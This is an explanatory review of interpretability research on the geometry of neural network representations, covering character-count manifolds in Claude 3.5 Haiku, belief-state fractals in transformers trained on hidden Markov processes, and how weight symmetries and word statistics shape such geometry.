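Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations about 90% of the way through the model for each number of characters remaining in the line and each length of the next token. The two quantities lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces, with little curvature. Suppose that r remaining characters move the activation r steps in a direction u, and a next token of length ℓ moves it ℓ steps in a perpendicular direction v. Projecting onto u − v then gives r − ℓ, which is 8 − 10 = −2 for "aluminum" and 8 − 5 = 3 for "tin". A threshold at zero separates the words that fit from those that don't.

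The right angle is convenient but not essential, since a linear readout can also separate overlapping directions. But if the number of remaining characters and the word length were added along a single direction, eight remaining characters and a ten-character word would have the same representation as ten remaining characters and an eight-character word.

On real text, a flat boundary in three dimensions predicted whether a newline came next with an AUC of 0.91, meaning it ranked a random newline case above a random other case 91% of the time. Part of the error arises because the model doesn't always expect the word that follows. The boundary shows that the decision is easy to read from the activations, but it is weaker evidence about the mechanism than the head's weights.

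### Interventions and misleading strings

Gurnee and colleagues removed the count subspace from one early layer by setting its coordinates to zero. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a newline, but changed little elsewhere. As a control, they removed a random subspace of the same size. Removing the two-dimensional subspace for remaining characters had the same effect as removing the count subspace.

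They also changed the count in the "aluminum" prompt by subtracting the average activation for the true count and adding the average for another count, at the last two tokens in three neighbouring early layers. If the model runs this algorithm, it should write "aluminum" once the new count is 40 or lower, because ten characters then fit. Changing only the six dimensions of the count subspace, or only the two dimensions for remaining characters, was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

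The subspace illusion is a smaller worry here than with DAS, because the researchers did not train these subspaces to affect the output. But they made the replacements on only one prompt, so the results don't show how often the method would succeed on others.

Another test changed the text instead of the activations. Some heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in listings of changes to computer code. If these heads measure the line's length, a stray "@@" should disturb the count. Gurnee and colleagues inserted one into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the line's length. Before the insertion, the model predicted a newline with a probability of 0.79. Afterward, it no longer predicted one.

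They then tried 180 two-character strings. Most lowered the probability of a newline only moderately. The few that lowered it sharply were mostly code symbols such as ">>" and "||", and strings that drew more attention away from the previous newline tended to have a larger effect. "@@" also misled the model when a prompt asked it to compare the lengths of two pieces of text, a task that didn't involve predicting a newline. Its answer then depended on how much text followed the "@@", as if the count had restarted there. This makes it less likely that code symbols interfere only by making the model expect a different kind of text.

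The curve of counts suggested that the model slides one curve along another by a fixed amount, which there would be no reason to expect if it looked up stored answers in a table. The researchers could then look for this operation in the weights of particular heads, and the interventions showed that the quantities it connects affect the output. The curve could not have established the algorithm without this further evidence, and neither could the circle of weekdays on its own.

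### Ten features or one curve?

The researchers started with probes and patches, not with the curve. These methods failed because the researchers were looking for the wrong quantities, such as a mixture of the current position and the line width. They made progress with a crosscoder, a kind of sparse autoencoder trained on several layers together, and with a graph of how its features influence one another on a given prompt.

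Ten of these features respond to the character count, each over its own range, and the ranges get wider as the count grows. For most counts, two features are active, and their relative strengths indicate where the count lies between them. On the word "called", for example, a feature covering counts of about 35 to 55 is active together with one covering about 45 to 65. Activations rebuilt from these ten features alone follow the curve closely, with slight kinks near each feature's direction.

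The algorithm can therefore be described in terms of features or geometry. In the feature description, "count about 45" and "width about 50" together activate "edge approaching", and every other combination has a similar rule. In the geometric description, the head turns one curve until it lines up with another. Both describe the same algorithm, since they have the same variables, in the same order and the same places, and predict the same results when a researcher changes the count. They are compatible because the features' strengths change gradually. If the features were strict on–off detectors, the descriptions would conflict because moving along the curve would change the output in steps, though an error of five characters blurs neighbouring counts anyway.

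The geometric description is much shorter than the one in terms of features. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra length of the feature description a "complexity tax", though they found the curve only by way of the features.

They also argue that the division into features is in some sense canonical, because crosscoders of different sizes learned features with similar ranges. Bhalla and colleagues are more sceptical of such divisions in general, because several equally good sets of features can cover the same curve and a new training run may find a different one. Even in Haiku, some features for the same counts respond to different line widths. The number ten is therefore best treated as a property of the crosscoder, not the number of states in the algorithm.

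### Similar shapes in other models

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for the count in models with public weights. In most of them, the average activations for each position formed a smooth curve, and three principal components explained 94 to 98% of the variance. Position was easiest to read in layers 3 to 18. But T-Tech wrapped all its text at 150 characters, so its probes may have partly read the space left in the line, which Haiku computes only after the count.

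A probe's accuracy in reading the position is a poor predictor of how well a model breaks lines. Pythia-160m had a probe R² of 0.74 but predicted only 36% of newlines correctly. Gemma-3-4B had an R² of 0.49 but predicted at least 64% correctly, as did every other Gemma 3 model that T-Tech tested. T-Tech did not test for attention heads that twist the curves, so its results support the claim that these models have a similar representation, but not yet that they run the same algorithm.

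*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examines attention heads that process other ordered quantities. Its twist score measures how much a head's query matrix changes the relative distances between values, with 0 meaning no change. In Qwen3-4B, the highest score was 0.80 for code indentation and 0.72 for the size of numbers. The heads with high scores kept the indentation levels mostly in order but scrambled the numbers, so a high score alone is not evidence that a head performs a useful operation. In Haiku, the evidence was that the head lined up two particular quantities at a steady offset.

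### What the line-breaking study leaves open

Gurnee and colleagues don't know how Haiku estimates a single line width from several earlier lines. It might use the length of the longest one, or give recent lines more weight. They also leave open how the model adjusts when the width changes within a document, and how it accounts for uncertainty in the count.

The explanation of the last step is also incomplete. The linear boundary works for one expected word of known length, but a word can consist of several tokens, and several words of different lengths may be likely. The model could add up the probabilities of all words that are too long and assign the total to the newline, but comparing its predictions on text with and without line breaks suggested that it doesn't. The researchers used only features, not geometry, to describe how the model chooses the next word.

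### A transformer with only two dimensions

Gaps like these could disappear in a network small enough to draw completely. In *Fully Interpretable Minimal Transformers*, Mahajne and Moldwin (2026) trained a transformer with one layer, one attention head and two-dimensional activations, so a flat plot shows each activation in full. The input is a sequence of numbers from 0 to 10 and plus signs. After each plus sign, the network has to output the most recent even number. Its error on these outputs fell from about 90% to nearly zero during training.

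For the sequence 4 1 + 4 6 9 5 +, the correct next token is 6, and one can follow the computation on the plane. The even numbers start out spread apart at the top, the odd numbers are bunched in the middle, and the plus sign is far from both. Each token's position in the sequence shifts its point slightly up or down. The head's matrices then place the keys of even numbers where they have a large dot product with the query of a plus sign, and this product is larger for later positions. The final plus sign therefore attends mostly to the 6 and hardly to the 9 and 5 that follow it. The head copies information from the 6, which moves the plus sign's point into the region where the output layers predict "6".

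The starting arrangement is compatible with many rules, such as repeating the first even number or the largest. Only the growth of the dot products with position shows that the rule is "most recent". As in Haiku, the argument depends on how the weights act on the shape.

Mahajne and Moldwin could also check every case. They plotted the queries, keys and values for all 96 possible starting points (twelve tokens in each of eight positions). The representations have only two dimensions, so information cannot bypass the plot through another subspace. Gurnee and colleagues needed interventions to address that possibility.

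The result may not apply to other networks. Mahajne and Moldwin note that two dimensions would not be enough for more complex rules, and that several layers or heads would make the steps harder to interpret. They analysed a network trained from only one random seed, so another run might solve the same task with a different arrangement of representations, or even a different algorithm.

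## Can the geometry be predicted from a theory before anyone looks?

In most cases so far, researchers saw a shape first and then looked for an algorithm to explain it. A theory that specifies the shape in advance can turn out to be wrong, so its success is better evidence. The most developed theory of this kind concerns networks that learn to predict sequences from a source that researchers know exactly.

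### Beliefs as points in a triangle

The source is a hidden Markov model, a process that is always in one of a few hidden states. At each step it moves to a state with fixed probabilities, then emits a token with probabilities that depend on that state. The best strategy for an observer who sees only the tokens is to keep a probability for every hidden state and update these probabilities after each token. This list of probabilities is the observer's belief state. With three hidden states, the belief state is three numbers that add up to 1, so it can be plotted as a point in a triangle. At a corner the observer is certain of one state, and at the centre all three are equally likely. The equivalent shape for any number of states is called a simplex.

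Let b be the belief as a row of probabilities. Let T(x) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i moves to state j and emits token x. Bayes' rule gives the new belief

b′ = b T(x) / (b T(x) 1),

where 1 is a column of ones, so the division makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Most of this research uses a process called Mess3, with states A, B and C and a token of the same name for each. In one version, the process stays in its state with probability 0.7 and moves to each other state with probability 0.15. It then emits the token of its new state with probability 0.6 and each other token with probability 0.2. This gives the matrix T(A):

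| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| C | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

An observer who starts with the belief b = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) and sees A computes b T(A) = (0.2, 0.067, 0.067), then divides by the sum to get the new belief, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If the next token is B, multiplying this belief by T(B) gives (0.096, 0.156, 0.052), and dividing by the sum, 0.304, gives (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

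Each token maps the whole triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy, pulled towards that token's corner. The next token does the same to the copies. After many tokens, the possible beliefs can form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at ever smaller scales.

### A fractal in the residual stream

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues predicted that a transformer trained on such sequences would contain this pattern. They trained one on Mess3, calculated the correct belief for every input, and used linear regression to map the network's 64-dimensional activations to the beliefs. The final layer's activations reproduced the fractal in a two-dimensional subspace. The result held when they fitted the regression on only 20% of the inputs. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every activation to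 the centre of the triangle.

Their other process repeatedly emits two random bits followed by their exclusive or. An observer can have 36 different beliefs about it, and many of them imply the same probabilities for the next token but different ones for later tokens. Distances between beliefs matched distances in the network's representation with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for distances between next-token probabilities. The network therefore keeps information that is useful only for later predictions. The layers together contained the full geometry, though no single layer did.

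Shuffling is a fairly weak control, because it also destroys information that an untrained network would retain. Abdullah X (2026), in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, compared trained and untrained transformers on processes with four hidden states. When the tokens revealed the state fairly clearly, a linear readout of the belief had an error of 0.029 in the trained networks and 0.032 in the untrained ones, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect match. A readout from the last four tokens alone had an error of 0.027. A belief depends mostly on recent tokens, and even random weights preserve information about those, so a readable belief is little evidence of learning. The fractal is better evidence, because Shai and colleagues saw it emerge only gradually during training.

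Regression can also find the wrong subspace. In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) changed the activations of Shai and colleagues' Mess3 network within three candidate planes. They compared the resulting outputs with those that Bayes' rule gives for the new belief.

| How they found the plane | Error in reading the belief | Error in the output after the change | Angle to the DAS plane |
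|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | 0.0001 | 0.214 | 89.8° |
| Ridge regression | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 28.9° |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 0° |

The plane found by ordinary regression gives the most accurate reading of the belief but has almost no effect on the output. Ordinary regression gives each principal component of the activations a weight equal to its covariance with the belief divided by its variance. A component that hardly varies can therefore get a huge weight from a tiny correlation. Ridge regression prevents this by penalising large weights.

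Changing the network's belief in the other two planes changes its predictions almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires, so the network does use its belief. But Emneby and colleagues made the changes just before the output layer, so their experiment tests how the network turns the belief into predictions, not how it computes the belief.

### Information that every good predictor needs

The main objection to treating this geometry as evidence about an algorithm is that any good predictor needs the same information. If two sequences lead to different beliefs, they will eventually require different predictions, so a perfect predictor has to distinguish them. Shai and colleagues cite a theorem showing this for recurrent networks, which carry all their memory forward in one state. For transformers, they treat it as a hypothesis about all the layers together.

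In the version of Mess3 above, the next-token probabilities alone determine the belief. The probability that the next token is A is 0.26 + 0.22 times the probability of state A, and the same holds for B and C. A table that stored the correct output for every sequence would therefore contain the fractal too. The final shape shows what the network computes, but many algorithms could produce it.

The linear format is a further finding, because good prediction doesn't require it. Shai and colleagues mention a transformer that Goldstein built by hand, which solves the exclusive-or task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. They also acknowledge not testing whether their networks perform Bayesian updates. Learning about the algorithm requires predicting something that would differ if the network reached the same belief another way, such as the shape at an intermediate layer.

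### What attention can compute in one step

Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, predicted the geometry of a transformer's representations from theory. Bayesian updating proceeds one token at a time, because each update needs the previous belief. But the first attention layer processes all the tokens in parallel. The vector it copies from an earlier position depends only on the token there and its place in the sequence, since no earlier layer has combined that token with the ones before it.

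The best it can do is start from the belief without any evidence, π = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), and add a separate correction for each token:

r = π + Σ (bₙ − π).

Here bₙ is the present belief of an observer who has seen only the token n steps back. Older tokens matter less because the state may have changed since. Suppose the process moves to each other state with probability m, and the probability of state A is p. One step later it is

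(1 − 2m)p + m(1 − p) = ⅓ + (1 − 3m)(p − ⅓).

Each step therefore multiplies the correction by 1 − 3m, or 0.55 when m is 0.15. The table compares the resulting probability of state A with the one from Bayes' rule.

| Tokens so far | Bayes' rule | Sum of separate corrections |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| A, A | 0.735 | 0.747 |
| B, A | 0.513 | 0.527 |
| A, B | 0.316 | 0.347 |
| B, B | 0.133 | 0.127 |
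| A repeated without end | 0.818 | 0.926 |

In the sum, changing the first token from B to A always adds 0.22. Under Bayes' rule, the same change adds 0.22 if the second token is A but only 0.18 if it is B. Over many sequences, the two methods therefore produce visibly different fractals.

Piotrowski and colleagues found both fractals in transformers with one layer. The activations after attention matched the sum of corrections, and the activations after the MLP matched Bayes' rule. Attention weights fell by a factor of about 0.55 per step and hardly depended on which tokens were present. The vectors that attention copied pointed towards the three corners of the triangle. The fractal after attention is evidence about the algorithm because we wouldn't expect a network that updated a running belief token by token to produce it.

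The theory also predicts that one attention head isn't enough when a process changes state very often. If m is above ⅓, the factor 1 − 3m is negative. With m = 0.5, for example, the process never stays in the same state, so evidence for A one step ago is now evidence against A. Attention weights cannot be negative, so one head can't produce signs that alternate with distance. Two heads can, if they copy opposite vectors and one attends to even distances while the other attends to odd ones. In the experiments, transformers with one head had distorted geometry and made worse predictions. Adding a second head fixed both problems, and the two heads split the even and odd distances as the theory requires.

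Piotrowski and colleagues observed the unexpected intermediate fractal and the decay of attention before they built the theory, so it did not predict those two results in advance. The equations that link attention weights, copied vectors and embeddings went beyond those observations, and most of them held. The exceptions were the embeddings at the first two positions, which had the opposite sign from the one predicted. The predicted shape was also less accurate when the probability that a state emits its own token was below 0.2 or above 0.6. How the MLP turns one fractal into the other remains unexplained.

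### The same information in a different architecture

*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) compares the geometry of the representations in transformers and recurrent networks that predict equally well. The networks predict the next step of a random walk on a grid, where the walker has to reach a set endpoint after 20 steps. The best prediction depends only on the walker's position and the number of steps so far.

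The transformers' first attention layer gives every past step about the same weight. After two steps right and one up, the average step is (⅔, ⅓), and multiplying by the number of steps gives the position (2, 1). Equal weights suit this task because an old step affects the position as much as a recent one, whereas in Mess3 older evidence matters less. The average step's two coordinates and the logarithm of the step count together explained 86 to 99% of the variance in the activations after attention.

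Sixty recurrent networks performed the task equally well. A linear readout could recover the same three quantities from their activations, but these quantities were mixed with other variation and did not form a separate stage. The task therefore determines which information a good network needs, and the architecture affects where and how clearly that information appears.

### Adding dimensions or multiplying them

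Text usually depends on several hidden variables at once, such as topic and tone. Suppose there are two hidden processes with two states each, and the probabilities that they are in their first states are p and q. A joint representation holds the probability of every combination:

pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q, (1 − p)(1 − q).

These four numbers add up to 1, so they vary in three dimensions. A factored representation holds only p and q, in two perpendicular dimensions. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.5, the joint probabilities are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and one can calculate p and q back from them. In general, N processes with d states each have dᴺ joint states, so a joint representation needs dᴺ − 1 dimensions. A factored representation needs only N(d − 1), which is d − 1 for each process.

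Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, tested whether transformers learn a joint or a factored representation. They ran five independent processes in parallel, each with a three-dimensional state, and encoded every combination of their outputs as a single token. This gave 432 tokens, with nothing to indicate that each had five parts. A joint representation would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions, or 135 to explain 95% of the variance, while a factored one would need 10 in either case. At the start of training, the network's activations needed about 100 dimensions to reach 95%, but this number fell sharply and settled at 11. The network represented the five processes in nearly perpendicular subspaces. Networks with room for the full joint representation also learned the factored one.

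In one experiment with dependent processes, the outputs of earlier processes in a chain influenced the later ones, and the network still ended up with about 10 dimensions. This representation loses no information, because the tokens reveal those outputs and one can still update each belief separately.

In another experiment, they replaced some tokens with random ones, which makes separate beliefs inexact. For example, suppose two hidden bits are equally likely to be 0 or 1, and a token reports both bits but is random half the time. After the report "0, 0", the probability that both bits are 0 is 0.625. Each bit on its own is 0 with probability 0.75, and multiplying these two probabilities gives only 0.5625. The results differ because the report is either correct for both bits or random for both.

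At every noise level, the networks' representations first shrank to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps, although this made their predictions worse than they could have been. The representations stayed that size when there was little noise, but slowly gained dimensions when there was more. Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased toward factored representations. Recurrent networks showed a similar but less pronounced bias.

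The output layer may explain part of the result. With independent processes, the probability of a token is the product of the probabilities of its five parts, so its logarithm is a sum. The network needs only 12 dimensions to produce logits that match these logarithms up to a constant. Shai and colleagues measured the dimensions after the last layer, where the extra dimensions of a joint belief would be useless. However, the token embeddings also had only about 12 important dimensions, which suggests that factoring starts with the input. An interchange intervention could test whether the network treats the five beliefs as separate variables. If it does, replacing the activations in one subspace should change only the corresponding process's part of the prediction.

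### Tests in language models

Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text, so theory can't supply an exact shape for a language model. One solution is to prompt the model with data from a simple, known source. *The Shape of Beliefs* gave Llama-3.2-1B lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions approximated the distribution, and its activations for different means lay along a smooth curve. When the mean jumped from 300 to 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, while the predicted spread first widened and took about 300 tokens to return to normal. Steering the activations in a straight line from one mean to the other also made the predictions too spread out, but steering along the curve largely avoided this. These results show that the model's belief has a geometry that affects its output. But the researchers measured the curve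 instead of deriving it beforehand, so the results don't test whether the model updates its belief in a particular way.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searches pretrained models for simplices without knowing the hidden states. It also tests whether points inside a simplex represent real mixtures of states or whether separate features tile the shape.

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a known hidden variable to otherwise ordinary text. A language model wrote 400,000 short documents while Jerpelea steered it at every token in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction usually stayed the same and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. A small transformer then learned from the text alone. A linear readout of its activations predicted the beliefs of an ideal observer with an R² of 0.49.

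Most of that match doesn't depend on the network having learned the ring. A control network trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven reached 0.41 on the same documents, 0.08 lower than the first network. The gap disappeared in the part of each document before the first change of direction, where having learned the possible changes gives no advantage. Jerpelea therefore attributes the gap to the first network having learned how the hidden variable moves.

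The network's average activations for the eight directions also contained the ring. Jerpelea used only text from before the first change, because after a change, traces of the previous direction could produce a ring by themselves. Of the 2,520 possible circular orders, the true one explained the most variance, 38%, while in the control networks it ranked near the middle. The ring shows how the network arranges the values of the variable, whereas a belief is a probability distribution over those values.

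## How much does geometry vary for reasons other than the algorithm?

Some networks contain a shape without running the algorithm it suggests. GPT-2 represents weekdays in a circle but can't answer weekday questions, and simple word embeddings have ripples like those in Claude 3.5 Haiku's representations of character counts. Redundant weights, the statistics of the training data and the ease of learning a feature can all change a network's geometry while its algorithm stays the same. The more these factors affect the geometry, the less a shape helps us tell which of two algorithms the network runs.

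### Changing the neurons without changing the output

Let H be the table of a hidden layer's activations, with a row for each neuron and a column for each input. The matrix HᵀH then contains the dot product of every pair of activations, and many methods for comparing networks use only this matrix. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, write it as a sum with one term per neuron,

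HᵀH = v₁v₁ᵀ + v₂v₂ᵀ + v₃v₃ᵀ + …

where vⱼ lists the values of neuron j on all inputs. The network's output is also a sum over neurons, but there each neuron's value has a readout weight. HᵀH leaves the readout weights out, so it can change while the output stays the same.

For example, the two-neuron network for exclusive or (XOR) described earlier computes ReLU(s) − 2 · ReLU(s − 1), where s = a + b. The table shows three ways to alter it. The extra neuron in the second row computes ReLU(b − a + 1).

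| Network | Activation for (0, 1) | Activation for (1, 0) | Activation for (1, 1) | Cosine between (0, 1) and (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | 0.89 |
| Extra neuron with readout weight 0 | (1, 0, 2) | (1, 0, 0) | (2, 1, 1) | 0.73 |
| First neuron duplicated, each copy with half the readout weight | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (2, 2, 1) | 0.94 |
| Second neuron tripled, with a third of the readout weight | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 3) | 0.55 |

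All four networks give the same output for every a and b, including fractions. In the original network, (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce the same activations. The extra neuron makes them differ even though its output is unused, so a researcher who saw that difference could not conclude that the network uses a separately from b.

Theiss and colleagues prove that a broad class of function-preserving changes to a network with one hidden layer consist of adding, duplicating and rescaling neurons, or undoing these steps. They divide HᵀH into an essential part, from neurons needed to compute the function, and an auxiliary part, from the rest. The essential neurons cannot all disappear. In a ReLU network, each one puts a fold in the output that some neuron has to produce. But rescaling can give each essential neuron's term in HᵀH any positive weight.

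### Two families of XOR networks

Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR from random starting weights. Of these, 296 reached almost zero error, and a clustering method sorted them into six types. In three types, with 156 networks in total, the output depends only on the sum a + b. In the other three, with 140 networks, it depends only on the difference b − a. One difference network, up to scale, is

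2 · ReLU(b − a) − ReLU(b − a + 1) + 1.

The difference network agrees with the sum network on all four pairs of bits, but not on every input. At a = b = ½, the sum network outputs 1 and the difference network outputs 0.

Researchers often compare two networks by correlating the off-diagonal entries of their HᵀH matrices, a method called representational similarity analysis. For the two formulas here, the correlation is −0.03. Adding the neuron 3·ReLU(b − a + 1) to the sum network, with a readout weight of 0, raises its correlation with the difference network to 0.99 and lowers its correlation with the original sum network to 0.08. Because the readout weight is 0, the sum network's output stays the same for every input.

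Two networks can compute the same function with almost unrelated geometry, or different functions with almost identical geometry. Theiss and colleagues call this a double dissociation. The geometry can vary more as the number of neurons grows. For 20 images with thousands of pixels each, 189 extra neurons are normally enough to bring the correlation between the network's geometry and any chosen geometry close to 1 or −1.

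An earlier proof, in *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025), covers linear networks whose output is W₂W₁x, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, does not change the output but can stretch and shear the hidden activations W₁x. In simulations, how accurately one network's activations predicted another's depended more on how much the networks' weights restricted their geometry than on whether the networks computed the same function.

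They also took a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons that classified handwritten digits and altered its weights until its activations for 1,024 training images together looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same class for every training image, although its exact outputs changed. In a separate test, they drastically changed the similarity matrix without changing the outputs at all.

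### When the function fixes the geometry

Constructions like the elephants show which geometries are possible, but training may never produce them. Braun and colleagues therefore asked what could favour one geometry over others that produce the same outputs. Good performance on new data doesn't, and neither does robustness to noise in the inputs. Robustness to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled noise in both layers of a linear network, the expected error grows with

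‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖²,

where X contains all the inputs and ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. A readout weight multiplies an activation, so an error in the weight does more harm when the activation is large. An error in an earlier weight does more harm when the readout weights after it are large. All the linear networks that minimise this quantity have the same HᵀH.

Theiss and colleagues prove a similar result for nonlinear networks that minimise the sum of their squared weights. If a ReLU neuron's incoming weight vector, including its bias, has length p and its readout weight vector has length q, rescaling the neuron leaves pq unchanged, and p² + q² is smallest when p and q are equal. The neuron's term in HᵀH then has a weight set by pq, which measures how much the neuron contributes to the function. Unused neurons only add to the sum of squares, so their weights must be zero. Duplicate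 neurons may remain, but their terms add up to the same total as a single neuron's would. In the sum network, the cosine between (0, 1) and (1, 1), which ranged from 0.55 to 0.94 in the table, must be 0.84 when the sum of squares is minimised.

This uniqueness holds under further conditions, which all six types of XOR network meet. It is less clear whether trained networks come close to the minimum. Weight decay, a common training method that penalises large weights, pushes them towards it. Gradient descent may do so too, since Braun and colleagues note that it can be biased towards solutions with small weights even without a penalty. Their digit classifier, trained from small starting weights, had a geometry that reflected the ten classes. Adding noise to the weights raised its test error faster after they had added unused neurons or rescaled existing ones.

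Both theories concern networks with one hidden layer. Theiss and colleagues say they do not cover redundancy across layers, and they do not claim to have found every network that computes a given function. Transformers also have attention and a residual stream, where a direction that one layer ignores may be useful to a later one. This makes it harder to tell which part of a transformer's activation is auxiliary.

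Even a unique geometry can reflect more than the task. In the linear networks with the smallest weights, the similarity matrix reflects both the structure of the task and the statistics of the inputs.

### How word counts produce a circle

Suppose the association between two weekdays in text depends only on how many days apart they are. Let it be 1 for a day with itself and halve with each extra day, to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The week wraps around, so Sunday is as close to Monday as Tuesday is. The seven-by-seven table M of these values is circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted by one place.

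Now multiply M by a wave that has the value cos(2πkj/7) for day j, where k is a whole number. The result for day i is

Σ c(d) · cos(2πk(i + d)/7),

where d runs from −3 to 3 and c(d) is the association between days that are d apart. Expanding each cosine gives one term with cos(2πki/7) and one with sin(2πki/7). The sine terms for d and −d cancel, which leaves λₖ · cos(2πki/7), with

λₖ = 1 + cos(2πk/7) + 0.5 · cos(4πk/7) + 0.25 · cos(6πk/7).

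Multiplying by M therefore only rescales the wave, so the wave is an eigenvector of M with eigenvalue λₖ. The sine wave with the same k has the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalues are 2.75 for k = 0, 1.29 for k = 1, 0.48 for k = 2 and 0.36 for k = 3.

Simple word-embedding models learn vectors from counts of how often words occur near each other. Karkada and colleagues explain that each coordinate of these vectors, taken across all words, is approximately an eigenvector of a table of word associations, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue. If M, the table for the seven days, were the whole table, its eigenvectors would be waves that complete k cycles per week. Centring would remove the constant wave (k = 0). The next two coordinates would be the cosine and sine waves with k = 1, which place the days in order at equal steps around a circle. These two would explain 61% of the variance,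 and the faster waves would add ripples to the circle. The derivation does not assume that the model adds days, so the circle could appear in a model that never does so.

The assumption fits real text well. In Wikipedia, the association between two months depends mostly on the time between them and decays roughly exponentially as that time grows. Karkada and colleagues used this to calculate the shape that representations of the months should form, and found that shape both in word embeddings and inside a language model.

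Even when the associations between months were removed from the table, the months still formed a circle in the right order, using 1,000-dimensional vectors for 25,000 words. The circle survived because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" occurs near "December" more often than near "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Because so many words carry the same information, a model that compresses ordinary text is likely to arrange the months in a circle even if it never has to calculate with them.

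Word counts explain only part of the circle that the months form in a language model. The position of "May" is distorted because the word has several meanings. When the prompt made clear that it meant the month, the circle became rounder from layer to layer, which the theory based on word counts doesn't explain.

A model can also compute with a shape that comes from word counts. Karkada and colleagues themselves cite studies in which language models do this with circles and curves, as Mistral 7B does with its circle of weekdays.

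### The same data can give several shapes

In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found that a network arranged the months in a circle even though its input contained no information about word order. The input was a list showing which of 10,000 words appear in a chunk of Wikipedia text. The network was an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and it had to compress this list into 1,000 dimensions. It also placed seasonal words near the months they occur with.

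This arrangement helps with compression. When "December" and "Christmas" appear together, the vector for "December" helps the network reconstruct "Christmas". When all twelve months appear, their contributions to "Christmas" nearly cancel, so the network doesn't wrongly output that word.

A smaller experiment shows how much the shape depends on the number of dimensions available. Prieto and colleagues created twelve features whose correlations form a ring, and trained ReLU autoencoders of different widths to reconstruct the same data. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle. With six to ten, they formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. With twelve, each feature was perpendicular to all the others. A missing circle is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the order of the months, since it may have had enough dimensions to store each month separately.

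Weight decay discourages the redundant neurons that make geometry ambiguous, but it also favours geometry that reflects the data, because representing words with shared directions takes smaller weights. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, related words clustered only weakly until Prieto and colleagues added weight decay.

Correlations in the data cannot explain every circle. In one version of modular addition, each pair of numbers appears only once, so no number occurs with another more often than the rest. The network's embeddings still contained circles, because it needs sines and cosines to compute the answer. Replacing everything outside the sine and cosine directions with its average removed over 90% of the dimensions, but accuracy was still 94%. Removing the sine and cosine directions instead reduced accuracy to 3%.

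One suggested check is whether a shape matches the pattern in which the values it represents occur together in the data. If it doesn't, the task is the more likely cause of the shape. For months and weekdays in a language model, however, the data and the task of calendar arithmetic would both favour a circle, so the check cannot show whether the model uses the circle.

### Decimal periods in number embeddings

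Similar geometry in many different models might come from a shared algorithm or from shared training data. One argument for a shared algorithm is that a hard task leaves few good solutions. Theiss and colleagues object that models tend to grow along with their tasks, so the number of possible representations need not shrink. Number embeddings are a good test of the training-data explanation.

*Convergent Evolution* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. They measured how strongly the embeddings vary with each period, and found spikes at 2, 5 and 10 in every pretrained model they tested, including transformers, recurrent language models and older word embeddings. The same spikes appeared in a simple count of how often each number occurs in the training text. Writers use round numbers more often than the numbers around them, so the counts rise and fall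 with these periods.

A spike doesn't guarantee that one can read a number's last digit from its embedding. In the proof, each number n = 10m + r, where r is the last digit, sits on a line at r + Bm. The Bm term adds nothing to the spikes at period 10 and its fractions, so the spikes are equally strong for every B. With B = 0, each last digit has its own point. With B = 1, the numbers 3, 12, 21 and 30 all lie at 3, and no readout can tell their last digits apart. But if the embeddings have no variation with period 10 or its fractions, a linear readout cannot identify last digits better than chance.

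The difference appears in trained models too. Fu and colleagues trained several kinds of network with about 300 million parameters on the same 10 billion tokens of text, then tested linear probes for remainders. They scored the probes on a scale from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect).

| Network | Probe for even or odd | Probe for the last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a newer recurrent design | 95 | 78 |
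| LSTM, an older recurrent design | about 0 | about 0 |

Yet the LSTM had a stronger signal at period 10 than the transformer. Numbers with the same last digit also varied a great deal in other ways, which obscured the signal.

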